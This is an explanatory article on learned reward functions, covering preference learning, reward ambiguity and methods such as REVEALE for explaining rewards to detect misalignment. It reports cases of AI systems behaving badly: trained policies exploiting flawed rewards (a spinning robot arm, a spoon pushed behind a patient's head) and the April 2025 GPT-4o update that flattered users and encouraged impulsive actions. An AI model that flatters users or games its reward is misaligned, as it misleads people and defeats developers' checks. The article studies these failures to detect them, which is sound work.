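# Explaining learned reward functions to detect misalignment and failures in novel scenarios

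## Learned reward functions and why several can fit the same data

A learned reward function assigns a numerical score to situations or behaviour and is inferred from human data. Engineers use one when they cannot specify the score themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where a simple formula over its sensor readings will often reward something other than what the person wanted. Inferring the score from people's behaviour or judgements avoids the need for such a formula, but engineers may not know exactly what the learner inferred. The result is often a neural network that nobody can read directly, and engineers then train another system to maximise its score. Methods for explaining learned rewards aim to show what the score depends on, preferably before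 engineers train the second system.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment; for a car, it might include the speed and anything in the road ahead. An action is what the agent does in a state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and a policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A reward function R assigns a number to each state (in some versions, to a state and an action, or to a state, an action and the next state). The score of a trajectory τ, written R(τ), is the sum of these numbers along it. Many formulations also multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. An optimal policy has the highest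 expected total reward.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes how using a learned reward separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The paper argues that someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. They would know what the agent was trained to optimise, but not necessarily what the trained agent will do. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) points out that reinforcement learning can go wrong even with a perfect reward.

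### Two ways to learn a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, so it requires someone who can perform the task. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, which means finding a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available. Many later methods assume only that the demonstrator is roughly rational, choosing a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(βR(τ)), where a larger β means a more reliable demonstrator.

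Learning from pairwise preferences asks for less, since a person only has to recognise good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for Atari games and simulated robots. To turn the answers into a reward, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from comparisons. The probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂ is

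P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / (exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(τ₁)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))), so only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of ten points about 0.99995. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap in Elo points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts R until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, to logistic regression on reward differences. (Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human slips do not die out as the gap in quality grows.)

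Developers train reward models for language models in this second way. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard reward model is a transformer that reads a prompt and a response and gives one score at the final token. It is fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of responses in which an annotator, or another language model, has marked the better one. The label doesn't record why that response was chosen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may choose a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer, and the model is trained only to rank the pair as the label does.

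### Which differences between rewards matter

Neither demonstrations nor preference comparisons determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Ng and Russell call the existence of a large set of rewards that make the observed policy optimal "degeneracy", and proposed heuristics for choosing the reward under which that policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. In preference learning, adding the same constant to the total rewards of both trajectories doesn't change the difference between them, so the predicted probability stays the same.

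Much of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes what remains undetermined about a reward function even with infinitely many demonstrations and comparisons, and which of the remaining differences a given use of the reward can tolerate. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which replaces R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. When the discounted rewards along a trajectory are added up, the Φ terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and so is the same for every policy. Two reward functions can therefore look very different and still lead to the same behaviour,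 which makes them harder to interpret.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that even adding a constant to the reward can change the optimal behavior in tasks whose length varies. Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 per step under one reward and +1 per step under another. The two rewards predict the same preferences between clips of equal length, but the first encourages the robot to find the exit, while the second encourages it never to leave.

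A learned reward is misaligned if maximising it leads to behaviour that its designers or users do not want. Such a reward can still agree with the intended one on everything in the training data.

### A car, a pedestrian and two dogs

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian walking two dogs. In the training data, the driver always stops for people with dogs, and a dog never appears alone. Four rewards fit this data. Reward A does not depend on dogs. Reward B favours stopping for pedestrians with dogs, reward C for pedestrians or dogs, and reward D for any object, including leaves and plastic bags. Reward C is the intended one, but the data do not distinguish it from the other three.

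Numbers make the point easier to check. Let h be 1 if a human is in the road and 0 otherwise, and let d do the same for a dog. Stopping scores 0. Driving on scores −10h under reward A and −10h − 10d under reward C. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these probabilities that stopping comes out ahead:

| In the road | Driving on, reward A | Driving on, reward C | P(stop preferred), A | P(stop preferred), C |
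|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and dog (the only case in the data) | −10 | −20 | 0.99995 | 0.999999998 |
| Human alone | −10 | −10 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
| Dog alone | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.99995 |

In the first row, both rewards put the probability of stopping above 0.9999, so a tester who saw only such scenes would have no grounds to object to either. For a dog alone, reward A scores stopping and driving on equally. Any gain from driving on, such as an earlier arrival, would then make running over the dog score higher than stopping.

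A and C are both data-consistent rewards, meaning that each ranks every pair in the training data in the order recorded there. Mahmud and colleagues define reward ambiguity as the size of the set of rewards consistent with the evidence. This size is a count if the set is finite and a volume if it is continuous.

Ambiguity often comes from a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. Tien and colleagues found a clear example in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. Nearly all the training trajectories brought the spoon in from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth correlated with the distance between them. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, so it scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than a spoon in the mouth.

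Demonstrations can also fail to determine a feature's weight when the feature varies too freely across them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at widely varying distances. Either the laptop does not matter, or the person was too occupied to pay attention to it. Merker and colleagues give each feature i its own reliability βᵢ, and the feature's true weight θᵢ affects the probability of a demonstration only through the product βᵢθᵢ. When βᵢ is close to zero, the product is too, and every value of θᵢ explains the demonstrations about equally well.

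### Why more of the same data need not help

In the car example, suppose driving on scores w_h·h + w_d·d, where the two weights can take any value. Since h and d are both 1 in every recorded scene, only the sum w_h + w_d affects how well a reward fits the data. Reward C has a sum of −20, as do −20h, which ignores dogs, and −30h + 10d, which scores driving at a lone dog ten points higher than stopping. These three rewards assign exactly the same probability to every comparison in the data, so adding more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. A very large dataset would eventually show that C fits slightly better than A (0.999999998 against 0.99995), but −20h has the same advantage over A because it comes from the sum being larger in magnitude.

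The measure of ambiguity shows the same thing. If the pair of weights can lie anywhere in a disc around zero, the ranking "stop for a human with a dog" rules out half the disc. A thousand more rankings of the same scene repeat the same inequality and rule out nothing more. One ranking of a scene with a dog alone would reduce the remaining half to three eighths of the disc and rule out reward A.

Mahmud and colleagues tested for this effect in five small simulated worlds, varying the training set from 2 to 2,048 trajectories and measuring how often the learned reward ranked trajectories correctly in changed test environments. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 128 trajectories for linear rewards and beyond 1,024 for neural networks, which confirms that more data alone does not close the gaps in a training set. The researchers built the gaps and the coinciding features into the data on purpose,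 so the results do not show how common such gaps are in practice.

The theory points the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between complete trajectories leave the reward entirely free at any transition that the training environment cannot reach, which is the situation of the lone dog if it exists only where the car will later drive. For demonstrations they have a stronger result, about environments that differ only in what tends to follow an action. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance. Rewards of 0 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of +100 and −100, and the demonstrator's policy depends only on the average. If the odds in the new environment are 60 to 40, the averages become 0 and 20. With suitable numbers the second average could come out at anything, so the demonstrations guarantee nothing about the new environment.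 (The result needs rewards that depend on the state that follows, as some formulations allow.)

Other kinds of data can help narrow down the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show, for a class of noisy demonstrators, that watching someone pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve much of the ambiguity left by a single environment. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) present a practical method in which a robot works out which features its demonstrations neglected, shows the person two trajectories that differ in those features, and states in words what it is unsure about. In simulation, concentrating the robot's uncertainty on the neglected features beat standard preference queries by up to 30.8% when few queries were allowed. The method needs a list of candidate features, so the robot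 cannot ask about something missing from the list, such as a dog. Mahmud and colleagues also observe that some missing scenes are dangerous or impractical to stage.

### What counts as an explanation of a reward

An explanation of a reward describes what the score depends on and how, in a form that a person can check. For Mahmud and colleagues, it consists of the reward's value at a chosen state and a feature attribution, which measures how much each input feature contributed to that value. An explanation might distinguish rewards that agree on every recorded choice. For example, rewards A and C both favor stopping when a human and a dog appear together, but a feature attribution for that familiar scene would give the dog some weight under C and none under A.

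Most methods in this field explain a reward function after it has been trained as a black box. They compute an attribution, draw a heat map, fit a simpler function to the reward or compare its scores on altered inputs. Because the explanation is separate from the reward function, it can describe that function incorrectly.

The alternative is to build a reward that people can read directly. Merker and colleagues use a linear reward, a weighted sum of named features such as the distance to the laptop, and its weights are the explanation. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) pursues interpretable reward modelling for human preferences more generally. A reward of this kind needs no separate explanation that could misdescribe it, but it is limited in what it can express. For instance, a weighted sum of h and d cannot penalise a human and a dog together while ignoring either alone, and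 if nobody supplied d as a feature, there is no weight on dogs to inspect.

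## What behavioural testing in familiar scenarios misses

Developers usually judge a learned reward by testing it, without trying to explain it. According to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), they commonly either compute the reward's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled comparisons or train a policy on the reward and assess the policy.

Researchers measure a learned reward function's accuracy by holding back some comparisons during training and counting how often the function gives the higher score to the option the person chose. Guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy near 1 shows that the function has done more than memorise its training pairs, and the test can be run without a policy. But the held-back pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, and accuracy measures only which option scores higher, not by how much.

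Training a policy on a reward shows the reward's consequences directly, but it requires a full training run. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the outcome also depends on the training algorithm, the policy's network and the computing budget. If people judge the policy's outputs, human approval is both the training signal and the test, so the two tend to fail in the same cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which human evaluators saw a gain of 9.4 after a language model was trained on human feedback, while a measure of its true performance fell by 1.8.

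A policy can also perform well only because it was trained alongside the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) includes a maze experiment with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together. Those policies performed reasonably, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did poorly. This suggests that the rewards were sensible only along the routes the first policies took.

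### Three robots with accurate rewards and bad policies

Tien and colleagues applied both tests to the same rewards in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. Feeding is the task with the spoon and the patient, and in Itch Scratching a robot must scratch a spot on a person's arm. The researchers knew each task's true reward and used it to label the comparisons, but did not show it to the learner.

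The researchers set up favourable conditions for learning the reward, with inputs that contained everything needed to work out the true one. To get varied behaviour, they made an expert policy act at random with probabilities from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2. Comparing every pair among 324 such trajectories gave 52,326 labelled preferences, and 60 separate trajectories gave 1,770 test pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

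| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned reward's score for its own policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the true-reward policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

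The last two rows show that in all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy trained on it above the good one. The poor success rates therefore came from errors in the learned reward, not from poor policy training.

In a fourth task, HalfCheetah, the learned reward was roughly right but the policy training fell short. The policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, against 86% for the true-reward policy, so on success rates alone the learned reward would look like another bad one. But with the largest dataset, the true-reward policy scored 816 points under the learned reward, while the policy trained on that reward scored only 191. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the inputs.

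### What the rewards had learned

The feeding robot's reward depended on the spoon's signed position, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it, rather than its distance from the mouth. For a spoon at −30, 0 and +10 cm, the true reward ranks 0 first, +10 second and −30 last, while a reward that rises with signed position ranks +10 first. The two rewards agree on any pair of positions in front of the mouth, so testing on pairs from the same source as the training data could hardly distinguish them.

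The researchers examined the rewards with gradient saliency maps, which show how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. For the feeding robot, the slope for the signed position was positive at nearly every step. With a correct reward, it would have turned negative once the spoon passed the head. But in front of the face, a correct reward also rises as the spoon moves towards the mouth, so a map of that feature in familiar states would have looked right. The researchers could examine states behind the head because they made the maps from trajectories of the failed policy.

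In Reacher, the policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked a merely folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored the spinning arm far above both, even though the true reward doesn't depend on speed. In the training data, states with high angular velocity happened to have slightly higher rewards, and the saliency map showed a slight positive slope for angular velocity. The researchers therefore also plotted how widely each input varied, and velocity had a very large range. A slope of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score if velocity varies by 2, but 10 if it varies by 100.

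Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities greatly improved the Reacher policy. It did not help in Feeding, because the reward depended in the wrong way on a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. A list of the inputs the reward depends on would not have revealed this error.

### How optimisation leaves the training data

The test pairs in these experiments came from an expert policy with varying amounts of noise, and such a policy seldom spins its arm at full speed. Policy training isn't confined to behaviour like that in the test data. It favours whatever behaviour the learned reward scores highest, including behaviour scored too high by mistake. A learned reward can therefore be accurate on almost all of a test set but inaccurate on the behaviour that training eventually produces.

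*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) demonstrates this process in a toy problem with one state and two-dimensional actions. The reward model was accurate on actions drawn from the initial policy. As training shifted the policy, the reward model became less accurate on the policy's current actions, and the true reward first rose and then dropped. Retraining the reward model with more weight on actions typical of the current policy restored its accuracy on those actions, and three rounds led to a nearly optimal policy. A reward model's measured accuracy therefore depends on the behaviours used to test it, and these change as the policy trains.

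Tien and colleagues penalised policies for moving away from the training data, but the policies got worse because the penalty was another score they could exploit. They also found that errors in the labels could make policies much worse while test accuracy stayed the same or rose. In one comparison, learned rewards with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than rewards trained on less data, whose accuracy was 0.985.

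Removing information about the food from the feeding robot's learned reward cut the success rate from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward needed it.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Work since 2024 has found the same gap in newer systems. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained rewards for a simulated robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. When the reward took images as input, its accuracy for pulling the cube was 1.000 on held-out pairs but 0.053 after the researchers swapped the colours. Guessing would score 0.5, so the reward had learned to go by colour.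 With numerical inputs instead of images, accuracy after the swap was still 0.867 for pulling and 0.987 for pushing. All of these rewards scored 1.000 on the original held-out pairs, so those results could not show which rewards would fail after the swap.

Wen and colleagues measured how closely a reward model's accuracy correlates with the performance of the resulting language-model policy. Nobody can write down the true human reward, so they trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true reward. Across the 90 pairings of a reward model with a stand-in for the true reward, the rank correlation was 0.75 when the policy picked the best-scoring of several responses. It was 0.61 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy more aggressively. Reward models of similar accuracy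 could produce policies of quite different quality.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which affects how fast a policy trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make policy training arbitrarily slow if it gives the policy's likely responses nearly the same score. This problem is slow training rather than a misaligned reward, but a benchmark that reports only accuracy would miss it too.

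Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why a count of wrong rankings says little about the damage. In a simplified model of policy training, the quantity that sets the probability of a response y grows at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) its reward and V the policy's current average reward. Suppose a mediocre response has a probability of 0.5 and a reward 0.1 above average, while an excellent one has a probability of 0.01 and a reward 0.9 above average. The rates are 0.05 and 0.009, so training at first favours the mediocre response and can stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response low would speed up learning. An error about a response that the policy almost never gives, on the other hand, has little effect.

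This last result holds only for a limited period of training, and the initial probability has to be exponentially smaller for it to hold longer. It is therefore consistent with the robots' problems, which came from behaviour that was rare in the data. Shang and colleagues built accuracy measures that weight wrong rankings by their likely harm. These usually predicted the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

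How much an error matters also depends on the environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, in which an agent crosses an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a goal and then waits a long time before it can try again. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, the wait lasts about 100 steps and each step in the intermediate state gives a reward of −1. Repeating the trip then averages about 1 per step. If a learned reward function assigns 5 to the intermediate state because people value it as a means to the goal, staying there averages 5 per step under the learned reward but −1 under the true reward, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that standard preference learning can produce this confusion when people judge short clips partly by what they expect to happen next.

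Accuracy is still useful. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, roughly indicated which weak models would do badly in PPO training. But models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similarly good policies, and when the reward model and the policy started from different base models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

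Several kinds of behavioural test missed a fault in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the release, offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had not told its testers to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations it used to decide on deployment measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

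OpenAI attributes the sycophancy partly to its reward signals. It trains its models on a weighted combination of signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post published days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Both posts give the company's own early assessments, and neither reports an experiment that separates the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes.

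OpenAI's comparisons with users also rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. A model trained to seek approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval, so this test was poorly suited to detecting the problem. People encountered the fault in ordinary conversations, and although the tests covered familiar situations like these, they did not measure the behaviour that went wrong.

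### Why examine the reward rather than the policy

Even if the policy is what causes harm, the reward may be easier to understand, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They quote an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a local friend drives a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can predict that they will arrive at the airport. Similarly, an agent's objective may be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference to grow as agents become more capable, because human objectives will stay about as complicated as they are now.

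This is a conjecture about objectives, and it may not hold for the networks that represent them. A language model's reward model is itself a large transformer, so even a simple objective could be hard to find in it. An imperfectly learned reward may also be more complicated than the objective its designers intended.

Diagnosis is a stronger reason to examine the learned reward. Michaud and colleagues observe that a failed policy does not show whether the reward was wrong or the policy training fell short, and the two faults need different repairs. Tien and colleagues could tell them apart because they could use the learned reward to score a good policy, which they had obtained from the true reward. Developers who lack the true reward could instead score human demonstrations, if someone can perform the task well. The reward can also be examined before anyone trains a policy on it.

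### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

Even a perfect explanation of a correct reward can be falsely reassuring, because the policy trained on that reward may learn to pursue something else that went along with it during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the agent should collect a coin that is always to the right during training. Agents can learn to run right instead, and such an agent may run past the coin when it is placed somewhere else, even though the reward was for collecting the coin.

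Different policies can earn the same reward in training, just as different rewards can fit the same data in the case of the pedestrian and the dogs. Someone who examined the CoinRun reward would correctly conclude that it depends on the coin, but would learn nothing about the agent's habit of running right. Tien and colleagues distinguish this problem from their own because they take goal misgeneralisation to involve a true reward signal throughout training. A developer who learns a reward from people and then trains a policy on it can run into both problems, so examining the reward cannot replace testing the policy.

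### The case for wider behavioural tests

Behavioural testing measures what people care about, whether a fault lies in the reward or in the policy, and it avoids alarms about harmless differences. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward in a small grid world with one goal and then added a second goal, which changed the reward's outputs drastically. A policy trained on these outputs still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even though anyone judging the reward by its outputs would have predicted failure.

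Behavioural tests other than accuracy on familiar pairs revealed most of the failures described so far, which suggests widening the tests. Chen and colleagues built Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark of six small tasks, for this purpose. In one task the agent has to fetch a key, and most keys in the training scenes are yellow. The test scenes use all colours equally often, which makes it possible to detect a reward for yellow objects. Two other tasks vary the position of the goal in the same way.

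The remaining three tasks show that a test can sometimes expose a failure without a new scene. The agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In the training data, agents often walk straight to the goal and stop, so still water is correlated with success. A reward function that depends on the water rewards the agent for standing still anywhere, and a policy trained on it can show this behaviour in the original environment. Whether a method did well depended mainly on how many of five training runs learned the spurious goal. In one task the standard method averaged 8.7 points with a standard deviation of 12.8, so a single run could easily have looked fine. Repeating the training is therefore a simple way to make a test more likely to catch the failure.

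Hwang and colleagues' colour swap does the same for accuracy, and without training a policy. Testers can also search for scenarios where a system does badly, rather than drawing scenarios at random. OpenAI does this when it has people attack its models before major releases. It responded to the GPT-4o episode largely with more testing of this general kind: sycophancy evaluations, an optional trial phase for users and more weight on hands-on testers' impressions.

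Someone has to decide what to vary in wider tests. Twenty features with two possible values each give more than a million combinations, and random sampling may rarely produce the one that matters. Chen and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues had built the misleading correlations into their data, so they knew which ones to break. Their simulators also supplied the right answer in every new scene, whereas a developer working with human preferences has to pay people to judge the new scenes, and those people can be fooled. An explanation of the reward could help a tester choose what to vary. In Reacher, the task is only to reach a target with little effort, so any sizeable dependence on angular velocity is suspect. A tester who saw that dependence could have tried a fast-spinning arm before training a policy. For the feeding robot, the tester would have had to think of looking behind the patient's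 head.

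## Asking the learner to explain its reward at familiar states

A tester who knew that a learned reward ignored dogs could expect trouble with a lone dog before seeing one. Mahmud and colleagues built a method on this idea, called REVEALE (reward verification and learning using explanations). A program explains the learned reward at states in the training data, a tester judges the explanations, and the program uses the judgements to correct the reward. The tester must be able to say what makes a state good or bad but, unlike in wider behavioural tests, does not have to foresee which scenes are missing from the data.

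### From ranked trajectories to a corrected reward

REVEALE starts from pairs of trajectories in which someone has marked the better one. None of the trajectories has to be good. Rankings like these provide information that demonstrations lack. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of an agent with three actions. One leads to the best state, one to the second best, and one to a state far worse than either. A demonstration shows only which action is best, so it also fits a reward that scores the other two states equally. An agent with that reward would have no reason to avoid the worst state if the best one became unreachable. Ranking all three trajectories rules this reward out. For linear rewards, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons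 leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations do, unless the demonstrations already imply every comparison.

The method then runs in a loop:

1. The program computes a posterior, which gives each candidate reward a probability in the light of the rankings: P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R). Here D is the set of ranked pairs, P(R) is the reward's probability before any data, and P(D | R) is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the rankings. The program picks the most probable reward.
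2. The tester picks some states from the training data, or the program picks them at random. For each one, the tester asks the program to explain the reward at state s, and the program returns the value R(s) and a feature attribution.
3. The tester passes or fails each explanation. The program stores those that pass as correct.
4. After a fail, a tester who knows the correct attribution can supply it. Otherwise the program draws another reward from the posterior and explains that one at the same state, and the tester says which of the two explanations comes closer to the right reasoning. A tester who cannot tell them apart can ask for more alternatives.
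5. The program computes a new posterior, P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) P(D | R) P(R), where C is all the feedback on explanations so far. It returns to step 2 with the new most probable reward and stops once every explanation passes.

The feedback in C constrains the reward. At a state where the program has stored a correct attribution, the reward must produce the same attribution. Where the tester preferred one explanation to another, the reward's attribution must be closer to the preferred one. For linear rewards, P(C | R) is zero if R breaks any constraint and the same for all other rewards. A reward can therefore fit every ranked trajectory and still be ruled out because its explanation is wrong. Mahmud and colleagues call such rewards deceptive.

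An all-or-nothing rule leaves no room for slips, since one mistaken answer can eliminate the intended reward for good. The loop may also fail to end. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *REVEALE*, an earlier workshop paper, print the algorithm in full, and it keeps going for as long as any explanation fails. If the intended reward depends on something that the list of features leaves out, there may be no candidate that satisfies the tester. (The workshop algorithm does keep the best reward found so far, judged by its fit to the trajectories and by its explanations.)

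### Three kinds of attribution

Mahmud and colleagues tried three kinds of attribution to the features that describe a state. The signed gradient, which they call "gradient as explanation", gives for each feature the rate at which the reward changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. A saliency map gives the absolute value of that rate, so it shows how strongly a feature influences the reward but not in which direction.

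LIME, a widely used method from 2016, samples states near s, records the reward of each one and fits a weighted sum of the features to those rewards by linear regression. The fitted weights are the explanation. Suppose a reward is 0 for a car travelling at up to 51 km/h and −10 above that. At 50 km/h the gradient is zero, because a tiny change in speed doesn't change the reward. A line fitted to the rewards at 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54 km/h has a slope of −1.5 per km/h, so LIME would show that speed matters. The weights depend on how widely LIME samples, unless the reward is linear, in which case they are the same as the signed gradient.

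### Finding the lone-dog failure without a lone dog

The table compares four rewards for driving on in the earlier example of the car, the human (h) and the dog (d). Stopping scores 0. All four rewards fit the training data because they give driving on a negative score when a human and a dog appear together.

| Reward for driving on | Score, human and dog | Signed gradient (h, d) | Saliency map (h, d) | Score, dog alone |
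|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10h (reward A) | −10 | (−10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 |
| −10h − 10d (reward C) | −20 | (−10, −10) | (10, 10) | −10 |
| −30h + 10d | −20 | (−30, 10) | (30, 10) | 10 |
| −30h − 10d | −40 | (−30, −10) | (30, 10) | −10 |

The second number in each signed gradient is also the score for driving at a lone dog. A tester who asks about the familiar scene and reads (−10, 0) therefore learns that reward A neither penalizes nor rewards running over a dog, even though no dog appears alone in the data or the test.

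The saliency map would also expose reward A, but it is the same for the last two rewards, one of which scores running over a dog ten points above stopping. The tester also sees the value R(s) and could use it to tell these two apart, since influences of 30 and 10 can add up to −20 only if the dog's weight is positive. But the constraints in REVEALE use only the attribution, so the program does not benefit from R(s).

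The attributions of a real learner may be less clear-cut. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a 2024 follow-up by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, illustrates the method with reward B, which favours stopping for a pedestrian with dogs. Its invented attribution gives 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the combination and 0.1 to other objects. The tester has to notice that 0.15 is too little for the dogs. The example also relies on the combination having its own feature, which keeps the reward linear. With a non-linear reward, the slope at one state is a weaker guide to what happens at another.

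An explanation reveals a property of the reward but not what people want, so the tester must supply the knowledge that dogs matter on their own. The explanation helps a tester who had not thought of a lone dog, since one who had could have scored that scene directly with the reward function. Twenty features can form many scenes, but a linear reward over them has only twenty weights, and the list includes the weight on dogs even if nobody was worried about dogs.

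### What the four propositions guarantee

Mahmud and colleagues prove four propositions about the method for linear rewards, R(s) = w · φ(s), where w is the list of weights. They assume that the intended reward also has this form, that every ranking and every answer is correct, and that the tester and the program measure the similarity of two explanations the same way. They use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

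Proposition 1 guarantees that as β, the reliability of the trajectory rankings, grows without limit, the posterior probability of any reward that contradicts a ranking or the feedback on explanations goes to zero. The intended reward remains possible, but others may too, and their number depends on the kind of explanation and feedback.

In the best case, signed gradients remove the ambiguity completely (Proposition 2). The gradient of a linear reward is w at every state, so one exact gradient from the tester reveals every weight, and a familiar state is as informative as any other. Cosine similarity leaves the overall scale open, but that is harmless. However, a person who could state every weight exactly could have written the reward function by hand, and nobody would have needed to learn it. Mahmud and colleagues describe this case as ideal and consider exact attributions hard to collect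 outside simple domains.

Proposition 3 covers testers who only rank pairs of explanations. If a tester prefers attribution x₁ to attribution x₂, the weights must satisfy

w · (x̂₁ − x̂₂) > 0,

where the hats mark vectors scaled to the same length. Geometrically, the answer cuts the space of possible weights with a flat surface through zero and keeps one side. If each random cut removes half of what remains, k answers remove a share of 1 − 1/2ᵏ in expectation. Seven answers would then remove 1 − 1/128, or about 99%.

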